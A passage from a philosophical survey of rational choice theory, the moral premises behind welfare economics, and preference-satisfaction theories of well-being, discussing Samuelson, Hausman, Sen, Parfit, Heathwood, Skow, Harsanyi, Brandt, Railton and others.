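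He then tentatively offers another way to defend completeness. One might say that a fully rational person has reasons that settle every choice she makes, because someone who chooses without reasons is not acting on her own principles and so is not fully autonomous. This argument makes sense of the axiom, but only by appealing to an ideal of how to live.

In *Expectational v. Instrumental Reasoning*, Thalos (2017) argues that maximising expected utility and taking the best means to one's ends can require different choices. Paul Samuelson once offered a colleague a bet on a fair coin toss that would win the colleague $200 or lose him $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets together. This seems sensible, because a single toss gives him an even chance of losing money. A hundred tosses would win him $5,000 on average, with only about a 1 in 2,300 chance of an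 overall loss.

Samuelson nevertheless argued that the colleague was inconsistent. If he would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach during the hundred tosses, each additional toss lowers his expected utility, so he should refuse the package too. Thalos objects that Samuelson's proof assumes the colleague could stop partway through. The result doesn't depend on this, because expected utility falls with each toss whether or not he can stop. But Thalos also objects more broadly that people pursue their goals through many decisions taken together and have no reason to want the kind of consistency Samuelson demanded. The colleague could satisfy the axioms by becoming willing to take the single bet once he was a little richer, but it isn't clear why he would be irrational if he didn't.

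In her later book *The Authority of Reason*, Hampton argues that even the instruction to take the means to one's ends has an authority that doesn't come from desire. Suppose Nadia wants to get over her cold, knows she needs sleep, and stays up on the sofa. If someone tells her she ought to have gone to bed because she wanted to get better, she can reply that she had that desire all evening and it didn't move her. Anyone who calls her irrational is holding her to a standard that applies regardless of how she feels. Many philosophers reject moral standards because they think nothing in a scientific picture of the world could have this kind of authority. On Hampton's argument, they would have to reject the standard of instrumental reason as well.

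A defender can answer that this authority is no more mysterious than that of logic, which people also ought to follow whether they want to or not. That seems right, but a defender who says this concedes that some standards don't depend on desire. Such standards aren't necessarily moral. Nadia's failure to look after herself may be foolish without being wrong, and a burglar can choose effective means while acting wrongly.

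### From rational choice to efficient markets

Explicitly moral premises come in when economists use the theory to judge policies and institutions. Hausman describes how this happens in two encyclopedia articles, *Philosophy of Economics* and *Ethics and Economics* (2005). Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. A rational person chooses whichever available option she most prefers. (This is a norm of rationality, but not a moral one.)
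2. People are self-interested, so each person prefers A to B exactly when she believes that A serves her interests better. (Factual.)
3. People know all the relevant facts. (Factual.)
4. A person's welfare is whatever is in her interest. (A definition of what is good for someone.)
5. So A is better for a person than B exactly when she prefers A to B. (This follows from 2, 3 and 4.)
6. Other things being equal, it is good to make people better off. (Moral. Hausman calls this minimal benevolence.)
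7. So, other things being equal, Pareto improvements are good. A Pareto improvement is a change that at least one person prefers and that nobody disprefers. (A moral conclusion from 5 and 6.)
8. Under ideal conditions, a competitive market in equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning that no further Pareto improvement is possible. (A mathematical theorem.)
9. So, other things being equal, such markets are morally good. (A moral conclusion.)

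The theory of rational choice supplies only the first premise, and none of the conclusions follows from it. Hausman points out that the theory doesn't imply that people are self-interested. A nurse who gives away half her wages can satisfy it too. Economists often simplify their models by assuming self-interest and perfect knowledge, but neither assumption is true of real people. Even if both were true, it would follow only that people's preferences match their interests, not that welfare consists in satisfying preferences.

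The moral part of the argument has gaps too. Suppose two people share ten loaves of bread, and each wants as much as possible. If one has all ten, the result is Pareto efficient, because any change would take bread from him. If each has four and the other two loaves go stale, the result is inefficient, because both could have had five. Minimal benevolence is a reason to move from four loaves each to five each, but it is no reason to prefer the efficient arrangement in which one person has nothing to the inefficient one in which both can eat. A second theorem shows that, under suitable conditions, a competitive market can reach any efficient distribution of welfare if people start with the right resources. But how to choose that starting point is a question of justice, which economists have usually left to others.

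Even unanimous preferences can conflict with other values. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000) notes that economists normally expect any reasonable notion of social welfare to satisfy the Pareto principle, under which social welfare is higher in one state of affairs than in another if everyone prefers the first. In 1970 Sen showed that the principle can conflict with even a small amount of personal liberty. In his example, a prude and a libertine have a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the libertine read it. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

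If each man may decide whether he himself reads the book, then society ranks leaving it unread above making the prude read it, and letting the libertine read it above leaving it unread. But both men prefer the prude reading it to the libertine reading it, so the Pareto principle ranks the prude's reading it higher. Society's ranking is therefore circular, like Maurice's. To break the circle, someone has to decide whether the two men's agreement matters more than each man's right to choose what he reads.

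Most policies make somebody worse off, so the Pareto principle rarely applies. The economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed looking instead for potential Pareto improvements, in which the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do so. If a new road is worth £10 million to commuters and costs villagers £6 million in noise and lost trade, it is a potential Pareto improvement even if the villagers receive nothing. Kaldor and Hicks thought that this separated the size of the total economic benefit from the question of who gets it. Hausman replies that nobody can evaluate changes that affect distribution while staying neutral about distribution. Approving the road without compensating the villagers requires some reason to think that their loss is acceptable.

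The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Economics* (2003) suggests that the theory of rationality may also influence policy less directly. Someone who thinks that rational individuals maximise may find it hard to insist that governments shouldn't maximise growth or welfare when freedom, rights or equality are at stake. This is a claim about psychology, since the two views are logically consistent.

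### How defenders reply

Some economists would reject the whole argument because they don't use the theory to say how anyone ought to choose. As Sugden describes their view, the theory is meant to predict behaviour, and "rational" just means consistent with the predicted pattern. If the predictions fail, economists should look for a better theory, and they needn't call the people who behaved differently irrational. This reply works for forecasting how much coffee people will buy if the price rises. But economists who take this view can't claim that people should obey the axioms, so they can't tell Samuelson's colleague that he made a mistake.

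A similar defence applies to welfare economics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* points out that many of the field's results are mathematical theorems, which clarify ethical values without committing anyone to them. Samuelson wrote in 1947 that economists may legitimately "examine the consequences of various value judgments" that they don't share. Economists can prove the theorem about competitive markets without sharing the values involved, but recommending a policy on the basis of the theorem requires a value judgement. But according to the survey *Philosophy and Economics*, most practising economists still regard judgements about Pareto efficiency, and the policy advice they base on them, as free of values.

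Other defenders accept that they are making a moral claim and argue for it. They would defer to people's preferences out of respect, as in Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy, or because they don't trust governments to know better. Hausman sees why the view that welfare is preference satisfaction appeals to opponents of paternalism, since it implies that overriding someone's preferences can never be good for her. He thinks there are many good reasons to be wary of paternalism, but he doesn't count among them the claim that people are always perfect judges of their own good.

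The appeal to respect is more convincing than the claim that people always prefer what is good for them, but it supports a narrower conclusion. Respect for Nadia is a reason to let her run her own life, but a much weaker reason to satisfy her preferences about how other people run theirs, as the example of the prude and the libertine shows. The Pareto principle treats both kinds of preference alike. Someone who starts from respect may therefore defend individual rights rather than efficiency.

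A further defence treats preferences as evidence. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) deny that welfare is preference satisfaction, because people have false beliefs and care about things other than themselves. This threatens cost-benefit analysis, in which economists measure a policy's benefits by how much people would pay for them. But Hausman and McPherson argue that preferences can still be good, if fallible, evidence of what benefits people. An economist could then use what commuters would pay for a road as a sign of how much it would help them, and give it less weight where they are badly informed or thinking of someone else's interests.

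A critical note, *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2015), replies that this is incomplete, because someone still has to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough evidence of well-being, or at least the best available. That would be hard to do without some independent idea of what well-being is.

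## Well-being as getting what one prefers

According to the preference-satisfaction theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Philosophers usually state the theory in terms of desires rather than preferences. A preference always compares two things, but Fanciullo points out in *On Sense and Preference* that someone can desire a thing without comparing it with anything. Each desire also has its own strength, so desires can be added up.

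### How the theory adds up a life

Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, sets out a simple version of the theory. It is about the desires a person actually has, not the ones she would have if she were better informed, and it consists of three claims:

1. Getting what she wants is good in itself for a person, and failing to get it is bad in itself for her.
2. The stronger the desire, the better or worse this is.
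3. The well-being in a life, or in part of one, is the sum of these goods and bads.

Only basic desires count, meaning desires for things for their own sake. Heathwood wants to turn on his CD player only because he wants to hear the Pixies, so hearing the band is good in itself for him and pressing the button isn't. He also requires the desire and its object to overlap in time. Someone who longs for fame today and becomes famous tomorrow, when she no longer cares, has gained nothing. How long she wanted something beforehand makes no difference, but how long she has it while still wanting it does. Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, multiplies a desire's strength by the length of time:

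well-being = sum of (strength × duration) for satisfied desires − sum of (strength × duration) for frustrated desires

Suppose Nadia wants to be on her phone with a strength of 4 and spends four hours on it. That is worth 4 × 4 = 16. She then spends twelve hours of Saturday wanting, with a strength of 3, not to feel so tired and ill, which subtracts 3 × 12 = 36 and leaves a total of −20. If she had gone to bed, she would have missed her phone for half an hour before falling asleep and woken up well, for a total of −2. The numbers are made up, but they show how the early night could be best for her although it was never what she most wanted that evening.

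A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function can't supply such numbers because its zero is arbitrary, and here zero must separate what is good for Nadia from what is bad for her.

Nadia might have had different desires if she had chosen differently, so the theory also needs a rule for comparing options. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines staying at home to read *King Lear* and being glad all evening that he didn't go to a party. His gladness doesn't show that he had the better evening, because he might have been just as glad to be at the party. He recommends judging each evening by the desires he would have during it. If he would be extremely glad to be reading but only mildly glad to be at the party, reading is better for him.

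Heathwood's *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”* illustrates an awkward consequence of this rule. A billionaire offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you, along with a drug that will gradually make you want them all and stop missing your old life. If the drug works well enough, the new life will contain more satisfaction than your present one. Parfit's rule then implies that you would be better off accepting, which many people would doubt.

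### A good that matters to the person

The theory's main attraction is that it never makes a person's good alien to her. Peter Railton wrote in 1986 that what is good for someone must be connected to what she would find compelling or attractive, and that any other view would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, considers this the most important reason for basing well-being on desire. For example, a recluse with no interest in friendship seems unlikely to gain anything from having friends who bore him.

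The theory also lets well-being depend on more than how people feel. Parfit borrows an example from James Griffin. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being euphoric and confused. A hedonist who judges experiences by how pleasant they are has to say that Freud made his last days worse for himself. The preference-satisfaction theory implies that his refusal made them better, because he got what he preferred.

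Railton's principle supports only part of the theory, though. It implies that nothing benefits a person if it could never engage her, but not that everything she wants benefits her. The principle is also compatible with a mixed view, on which a life goes best when a person wants and gets things that are worth wanting, such as knowledge. Heathwood suspects that Parfit found a view of this kind the most attractive.

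People who agree on what is good for someone can still disagree about why it is good. Hardly anyone wants to be deceived. On the preference-satisfaction theory, deception is bad for people because they don't want it, while objective list theorists think that people don't want it because it is bad for them.

### Wanting what is bad for you

The most common objection is that people often want things that are bad for them. Heathwood imagines being thirsty and drinking from a river that, unknown to him, is polluted. He gets what he wants, and then he is sick for days.

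He replies by distinguishing what is good in itself from what is good all things considered. Drinking satisfies one desire, but the illness frustrates many others, including a strong desire not to feel ill, so the theory implies that the drinker would have been better off thirsty. To test whether quenching the thirst was good in itself, he compares two lives that end a few minutes later, before the illness starts. In one the drinker's throat is still parched, and in the other he has had his drink. The second seems better. He treats a fear of the dentist the same way, arguing that avoiding the drill is bad for the patient only because of the toothache and the meals he can't eat later.

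Desires that come from advertising are often bad in another way. If Heathwood buys a gadget after watching late-night infomercials and no longer wants it when it arrives, he has gained nothing, because he never had it while he wanted it. If he keeps liking it, he thinks the purchase was good for him, unless he couldn't afford it.

This defence doesn't work for people who want terrible or pointless things and get them without frustrating their other desires. Heathwood discusses a terrorist who wants nothing more than to see children suffer, and succeeds. He accepts that the terrorist's life is going well for him, and suggests that this is partly why the case is so outrageous. John Rawls's example is a man who wants only to count blades of grass, and Parfit adds that this man knows he could do important work in applied mathematics instead. Heathwood says that the grass-counter's life lacks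 excellence and achievement, but that these are different from well-being. Forcing the man to stop counting would probably harm him.

That seems right about the grass-counter. But to defend his view, Heathwood has to weaken the connection between well-being and what other people should do. He thinks the terrorist has a reason to go on, since it benefits him, but suggests that this needn't give anyone else a reason to help. If so, showing that something would satisfy a person's preferences isn't enough to show that anybody else has a reason to provide it. Hausman's premise of minimal benevolence, that other things being equal it is good to make people better off, would need exceptions.

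### Strangers and distant events

Heathwood nevertheless thinks the simple theory is "probably false", because people have desires about things that seem to have nothing to do with their own lives. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with what seems to be a fatal disease and strongly wanting her to be cured. She is cured much later, when he has forgotten the meeting. He finds it implausible that this makes his life go better. Philosophers call this the case of the stranger on the train, after a similar example earlier in Parfit's book.

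Heathwood's overlap requirement deals with this version, because Parfit no longer has the desire. But suppose Parfit thinks about her every week and never finds out what happened. He still has the desire when she recovers, so the theory implies that her recovery benefits him.

Parfit's solution, the Success Theory, is to count only desires about one's own life. He imagines being an exile who will never hear from his children again. If an avalanche kills one of them, this isn't bad for him, because his wish for them to live well was about their lives. But if one of them can't find work because of the education he chose for her, this is bad for him, because he wanted to be a successful parent and he wasn't. Parfit thinks it would be just as bad for him if this happened after his death, since as an exile he wouldn't have known about it anyway.

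Elsewhere in the book, Parfit is reluctant to say something similar about the painter Turner, who wanted his pictures shown together in a gallery of their own. He finds it implausible that people are harming Turner by not building the gallery more than a century after his death. Yet Turner's wish seems to be as much about his life's work as the exile's was about being a parent.

The Success Theory also excludes too much. Heathwood's counterexample is a sports fan who cares more about her team's winning than about most things in her own life. A win seems good for her, though the desire isn't about her. He has suggested requiring instead that the person be aware of getting what she wants, which includes the fan and excludes the stranger's unknown recovery. But this implies that a husband's secret affair doesn't harm his wife if it never affects her experience, and many people think it does.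 Heathwood notes that Lukas (2010) instead accepts that the stranger's recovery is good for Parfit. No solution has won general agreement.

### Self-sacrifice and two kinds of wanting

In 1980 Mark Overvold argued that desire theories make self-sacrifice impossible. Self-sacrifice is a voluntary, informed act against one's own interests. But a person who acts voluntarily and knows the facts is doing what she most wants, and desire theories seem to imply that this is best for her.

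Adding up satisfied desires over a whole life solves part of the problem. Suppose you divert a runaway trolley onto yourself to save five workers. By this count, you act against your interests even though you most want this outcome, because dying leaves you with far fewer satisfied desires than the alternative.

Smaller sacrifices are harder to explain, because they don't take away the person's future. In Heathwood's example, you and a friend both badly want the last slice of pizza. You say you are full and let your friend have it. You crave it all evening, but you never wish you had chosen differently. This looks like a small sacrifice, yet you got what you most wanted, which was for your friend to have the slice, and you went on wanting that. Some philosophers would not count desires on behalf of other people, but then devoted parents would gain nothing directly when their children do well.

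Heathwood answers that "want" has two meanings. In the behavioural sense, a person wants whatever she is disposed to try to get, so she wants to do anything she does voluntarily. In the other sense, she wants only what she is genuinely attracted to, meaning that it appeals to her and she is at least somewhat enthusiastic about it. He thinks that only genuine attraction matters to well-being. In the behavioural sense, you wanted your friend to have the pizza, but what appealed to you was having it yourself, so you lost out. If you had been delighted to watch your friend eat it, and would have felt guilty keeping it, giving it away might have been best for you.

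The distinction also helps with the case of a smoker who spends a month resisting cigarettes. At every moment he does what he most wants in the behavioural sense, so a theory based on that sense implies that he had a good month, but he would say it was miserable. The distinction also explains why Lois, a museum visitor, gains nothing from the satisfaction of her desire not to be eaten by a dinosaur, which she forms when she overhears someone talking about them. She would choose to avoid that fate over almost anything else, but it is so unlikely that she feels nothing about it.

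Heathwood thinks a being with only behavioural desires would gain nothing by winning a game of chess. If winning doesn't appeal to it and losing doesn't bother it, then in his view it gets no more out of the game than Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, did. People who are inclined to think that any creature with goals does better by achieving them will probably not be convinced.

In *A Defence of the Desire Theory of Well-being*, Mariqueo-Russell (2023) offers a different solution, which is to deny that desires always motivate people in proportion to their strength. Your desire for the pizza could then have been stronger than the one you acted on.

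### The addictive drug

Parfit has another objection to adding up desires. He offers to inject you with a drug that will make you wake up every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The dose is neither pleasant nor painful, and you will always have plenty, though going without would soon become very painful. You would rather not be an addict, but this desire is much weaker than the one you will satisfy every morning for the rest of your life. The injection therefore increases your total desire satisfaction, so the theory implies that it makes you better off.

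A preference theory could ignore any desire that a person would prefer not to have. Parfit replies that someone in agony very strongly wants it to stop, and would also prefer not to have that desire. If the theory ignored her desire, it would imply that her agony isn't bad for her.

He therefore turns to what he calls global preferences, which are about a whole life or a large part of one. You would prefer a life without the addiction, and you already considered the morning doses in forming that preference, so they don't need to be counted again. In his second example, he could have either fifty wonderful years, full of love and achievement, or an endless life that is barely worth living, with a few small pleasures each day. Over enough time, the endless life's satisfactions add up to more, but he would prefer the fifty years and thinks they would be better for him.

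Animals have no global preferences, and neither do people who live entirely in the moment, but their lives can still go well or badly. Appealing to global preferences also brings back the problem of self-sacrifice, because the person who diverts the trolley prefers, on the whole, the life that ends there.

Heathwood uses genuine attraction here too. He thinks Parfit's addict is disposed to take the drug without finding it at all appealing, much like Warren Quinn's example of a man who has an urge to turn on every radio he sees. Satisfying such urges does neither of them any good. If the drug does appeal to the addict and really has no bad effects, Heathwood accepts that it benefits her, as a new hobby would. This answers the drug case well, but not the case of the endless life, whose small pleasures presumably do appeal to the person living it. Parfit's preference for the fifty years remains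 a reason to doubt that well-being is a simple sum.

### Wanting to be badly off

Suppose a man who feels guilty about past crimes wants to be badly off and takes a hard, boring job that makes him miserable. Heathwood accepts that getting his wish is good in itself for him, but the job frustrates so many of his other desires that he is still badly off overall.

This works only if the wish to be badly off is weak enough. Skow describes a person whose desires for things like cold beer and warm weather mostly go unsatisfied, and together contribute −6 to his well-being at a given moment. He also wants, with a strength of 10, his well-being at that moment to be below zero. If this desire is satisfied, his well-being is −6 + 10 = 4, which is above zero, so the desire is not satisfied. If it is not satisfied, his well-being is −6 − 10 = −16, which is below zero, so it is satisfied.

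Heathwood replies that everybody faces paradoxes like this, whatever their theory of well-being. If someone's only desire is that none of his desires be satisfied, that desire is satisfied exactly when it isn't. Perhaps nobody can have such a desire. Skow doubts that this answer extends to the desire to be badly off, since a man full of self-loathing seems able to want that. Extending it would also imply that there can't be two people, A and B, such that A's only desire is that B be well off and B's only desire is that A be badly off.

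Skow's own solution is to let desires be satisfied by degrees, from 1 (completely satisfied) to −1 (completely frustrated). Let W be the man's well-being at that moment, and let M be the furthest it can get from zero in either direction. On the simplest rule, his wish to be badly off is satisfied to degree −W/M, so that it is completely satisfied when he is as badly off as possible. Then:

W = −6 + 10 × (−W/M)

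If M is 20, the solution is W = −4. The wish is satisfied to degree 0.2 and adds 2 to the −6, so he is badly off without any contradiction. Other rules also avoid the contradiction, as long as the degree of satisfaction changes continuously with W.

One drawback of Skow's solution is that nobody could have a wish to be badly off that is completely satisfied when their well-being is just below zero and not at all satisfied when it is above zero. Skow also leaves open how to measure degrees of satisfaction in general. He suspects that a runner who wants to finish a marathon in three hours, and takes a minute longer, has partly got what she wanted, but he has no formula for how much. His solution removes the contradiction, but it requires giving up the simple idea that a person either gets what she wants or doesn't.

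### Preferences as evidence

Hausman and McPherson avoid these problems because they treat preferences only as evidence of what is good for people. They think this evidence is reliable when people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve those interests. Someone who gives away the last slice of pizza fails the first condition, and someone who drinks from a polluted river fails the second. Neither case is a counterexample to their view, because they never claimed that a person's preferences always match her good.

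*Preference Satisfaction and Welfare* (Hausman 2012) argues that well-being does not consist in satisfying preferences, even informed ones, which are those people would have if they knew the facts and reasoned well. Hausman also thinks preferences matter less to policy than economists usually assume. In *Why Satisfy Preferences?* (2012), he argues that there is little reason to satisfy people's preferences where they are not good evidence of what will benefit them.

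Heathwood's distinction between two kinds of wanting makes it harder to infer people's well-being from their choices. In an example of Hausman's that Fanciullo discusses, Jill drinks water with her dinner because she promised her husband to stay sober, though she would have liked wine. Her choice shows that she preferred water in the behavioural sense. Fanciullo argues that only the other sense, in which she preferred wine, is closely connected with her welfare. An economist who saw only what Jill drank would wrongly conclude that she preferred water in that sense too.

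Hausman and McPherson claim that welfare economics doesn't depend on any philosophical theory of well-being. In *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Alexander Sarch objects that they haven't yet shown that preferences are good enough evidence of well-being, and their claim makes this objection harder to answer. An economist could check whether people who got what they chose felt happier, or whether they had more friends and better health, but a hedonist and an objective list theorist would disagree about which comparison matters.

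Hausman and McPherson could reply that the theories agree about many ordinary cases. If a family pays for heating and is then warm, healthy and glad of it, the choice was good for them on any of these views. Enough cases like this would give economists some reason to trust what people choose to buy. But that reason is much weaker when the theories disagree about a choice, such as Freud's refusal of painkillers.

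## Correcting preferences for ignorance, error and adaptation

Philosophers who base well-being on preferences usually count only the preferences a person would have after correction for ignorance and bad reasoning. In Heathwood's example, a thirsty man drinks from a river without knowing it is polluted. He wouldn't want the water if he knew what was in it, so on this view drinking it does him no good. Heathwood calls correction the standard solution, but he defends counting actual desires.

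### True preferences

In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977), Harsanyi separates a person's "manifest" preferences, which show in his behaviour, from his "true" ones. His true preferences are those he would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in the state of mind that most helps rational choice. Harsanyi thought this left his principle of preference autonomy intact, because the standard is still the person's own preferences.

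In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), Harsanyi gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia. Ron wants medicine B because he thinks it is the best treatment, but only medicine A would work, so his informed preference is for A. Harsanyi treats addiction in the same way. An addict may decide after careful thought that he should give up his drug, and still give in whenever he feels the urge. Harsanyi takes the considered decision as the addict's informed preference, at least if the addict shows that he means it, for example by seeking medical help. If another addict considers the facts just as carefully and decides to keep using the drug, Harsanyi accepts that decision too.

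He doesn't count "spurious" preferences, such as a neurotic man's compulsion to wash his hands all day. Excluding them already goes beyond supplying facts, since the man may know that his hands are clean.

Harsanyi also excludes some preferences that may survive every correction. When he adds up people's utilities to judge what is best for society, he leaves out preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argues that utilitarians help people out of goodwill, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person could oblige anyone to help him hurt another. This limits what other people owe the sadist but doesn't imply that cruelty is bad for him, so Harsanyi could agree with Heathwood that a successful terrorist's life is going well for the terrorist.

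Excluding envious preferences requires a moral judgement that can't be derived from the preferences themselves. A tenant who is upset by his landlord's third car may be envious, or he may think the rent is unjust, and whoever adds up the utilities has to decide which. Harsanyi wanted a general theory of which interests are legitimate, but left it for another occasion.

### Exposure to facts

The moral philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a more specific procedure in 1979, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments, without anyone telling her what is good or bad. Brandt counted the desires that survive as rational. Suppose a woman's parents punished her for playing when she was small, and she now can't enjoy a game. If she kept reminding herself that nobody will punish her any more, her dislike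 of games would probably fade, so Brandt would call it irrational.

Critics objected that almost any desire acquired in childhood might conceivably fade under this treatment. Brandt answered that a desire is irrational only to the extent that the treatment "would actually diminish it". Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, replies that there is no distinction between what might diminish a desire and what would, because both concern a treatment that hasn't taken place. But doctors routinely make this distinction, since a drug that could conceivably cure a patient often wouldn't. A more serious problem for Brandt is that his test counts a mild prejudice as irrational but one too deep for any fact to shift as rational.

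The procedure also requires someone to choose how to present the facts, and the result may depend on that choice. Velleman (1988) raised this objection in *Brandt's Definition of Good*. A harder version of Ron's decision illustrates it.

Suppose two medicines would now work for Ron, who plays the cello. Medicine A would cure him in a week but has a 1 in 200 chance of permanently damaging his hearing. Medicine C is safe, but he would spend five weeks in bed. On von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale of gambles, let a quick cure with good hearing have a utility of 1 and a quick cure with damaged hearing 0. A's expected utility is then 0.995, so Ron should take A if C's utility for him is below 0.995 and C if it is above.

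Ron reads a leaflet with the figures in it and decides he would accept a risk of up to 2% to avoid five weeks in bed. That puts C at 0.98, so he should take A. But if he had spent the afternoon listening to recordings that imitate the damage, he might have accepted a risk of at most 0.1%. That would put C at 0.999, so he should take C. In both cases he knows that A's risk is 0.5%, and he makes no mistake in reasoning.

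Giving Ron both the leaflet and the recordings doesn't solve the problem, because he would also need an equally vivid idea of five weeks in bed, and nobody can measure whether two ideas are equally vivid. His choice also depends on his state of mind. With a fever he would sacrifice a lot to get well quickly, but a month later he may have forgotten how bad it was. Whoever decides which state is "most conducive to rational choice" is partly deciding how much the fear of losing music should count. These problems don't affect the original choice between a medicine that works and one that doesn't, because Ron would want A however he learned the facts.

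### The ideal adviser

Something a person would want for himself if he were informed may be useless to him as he is. In James Griffin's example, a person might love caviar if he had trained his palate, but he hasn't, so giving him some now would not benefit him.

Peter Railton's solution was to treat the informed self as an adviser. On his view, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information and reasoned without error. The adviser in Griffin's example can therefore enjoy caviar himself and still recommend a sandwich to his less informed self.

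But the adviser must also want the right things for the person he advises, and his knowledge doesn't guarantee that he will. Heathwood points out that the adviser might find his actual self's ignorance pathetic and wish him ill. We could stipulate that the adviser is benevolent, but benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, so the theory would rely on the concept it was supposed to define.

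Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that even a kind adviser needs a standard for adjusting his own tastes to someone else's life. If he leaves out expensive wine because his actual self wouldn't enjoy it enough to justify the price, he is already relying on ideas of pleasure and well-being. Shemmer also imagines an adviser who has converted to a religion, which the facts permit but don't require, and who now wants his actual self to convert too, though the actual self has no reason to. Shemmer would therefore require the adviser to be able to justify his advice, at least in principle, to someone his actual self has good reason to trust. He thinks a version of Railton's theory with this requirement is coherent but still conflicts with ordinary intuitions about well-being.

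### Can one mind compare rival lives?

A fully informed adviser must know what it would be like to live each possible life. David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) argues that this requirement makes the approach unworkable. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* reconstructs his argument and describes two ways the adviser might learn about these lives.

The adviser could live the different lives one after another. But someone who has spent twenty years in a city can't find out what village life is like for a person who has never known anything else, because her memories of the city affect how she experiences the village. The adviser could instead forget each life before he starts the next. He would then judge each life without the influence of the others, but his verdicts may conflict, and he would need some further way to weigh them.

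Connie Rosati made a related objection in 1995. According to a review by Norlin (1995), she thinks that fully appreciating a life of sympathetic attention to others takes a different kind of personality from fully appreciating a life of obtuseness. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so adaptable that he had no personality of his own on which to base a preference. Rosati also doubts that people would always care what their advisers wanted. A tactless woman's adviser needs empathy to understand how much her remarks hurt her friends, but if she has none herself, his advice may not move her.

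Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that he is impossible. Gwern's main reply is that Sobel's argument assumes the adviser must never make a mistake, a standard no moral theory could meet. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* adds that a theory of well-being needn't rank every pair of lives. These replies seem right, though limited. An adviser who can't rank a monk's life against a racing driver's can still tell Ron which medicine works.

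Requiring less information also helps. Fumagalli (2025) argues in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* that the objections of Sobel and Rosati affect only "ideal" theories, which require complete information and unlimited powers of thought. The informed theories he defends require reasonably accurate information about the available options, and the amount can vary with the person and the choice. But someone must then decide when a person knows enough, and in the case of Ron's hearing, the answer can depend on how much information counts as enough.

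More information may not help if a person's standards change with the life she chooses. In an example from Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, a person who marries will become a perfectionist about marriage and wish she were single. If she stays single, her standards will be lower and she will wish she were married. She can know all this in advance and still have no fixed set of preferences by which to judge the two lives.

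### Why correct preferences at all?

David Enoch raised a more basic problem in 2005. If satisfying someone's preferences is what makes things good for him, it isn't clear why anyone should correct them first. People check the batteries in a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch determined the time, it could never be wrong and nobody would have a reason to check it. The obvious reason to correct someone's preferences, that they would then be a better guide to his good, likewise assumes that his good is something other than satisfying them.

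A preference theorist can answer this in Ron's case. He wanted medicine B only because he wanted to get well, so correcting his mistake helps him get something he already wants. The answer works less well for things people want for their own sake. A man who loves counting blades of grass might lose interest if he read more mathematics. It is hard to say why that should count against what he enjoys now, unless mathematics is better for him.

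### The inner rational agent

Behavioural economists, who study how people depart from the standard theory of choice, have put corrected preferences to practical use. Some recommend "nudges", such as moving fruit to the front of a cafeteria counter, to steer people towards what they would choose if they reasoned well. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that this approach models a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell.

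One of their examples is an experiment that Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler published in 1990. Some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others were given a mug and said at which prices they would sell it. Everyone could end up with either a mug or some money, but the choosers valued the mug at a median of $3.12 and the sellers at $7.12. Being told that the mug is yours seems a poor reason to value it twice as highly. But the experiment doesn't show whether the choosers' value was too low or the sellers' was too high.

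Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, but is otherwise like an ordinary man called Joe. Joe is more likely to take cream cake if it is prominently displayed. SuperReasoner knows everything there is to know about cake, but he may not be able to work out from that whether he feels like some today, so the display could influence him too. Economists who call Joe's choice an error are assuming, without evidence, that better reasoning would give him a fixed preference. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are mistakes, as when people pay more than they need to for the same electricity.

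Fumagalli replies that economists don't need an inner agent. They can check whether a person's preferences are consistent and rest on accurate information without assuming anything about how he formed them. In *The Econ within or the Econ above*, Beck similarly bases correction on how well a person's preferences fit together instead of on the reasoning process behind them.

Fumagalli illustrates his reply with a method from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. They count one option as better for someone than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available, ignoring choices in which she demonstrably misunderstood her options. Suppose one student valued the mug at $3.12 when choosing and $7.12 when selling. The method implies that she is better off with $10 than with the mug, and with the mug than with $2, but it doesn't rank the mug against $5. Fumagalli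 thinks that such ranges are often informative enough, and that few people are so inconsistent that economists can learn nothing about their informed preferences.

This removes the inner agent but gives up much of what the planners wanted. The cafeteria manager has to put something at the front, and she can't use the method to decide what that should be for customers who take whatever is there. The method also requires someone to decide that the cake's position is irrelevant to its value, which is the kind of judgement Broome thought decision theorists need when they say which differences between outcomes may matter. Fumagalli accepts that economists usually have to make assumptions about what welfare is when they reconstruct preferences, but he attributes this to the concept of welfare rather than to a fault in his theory.

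### Preferences that fit a narrow life

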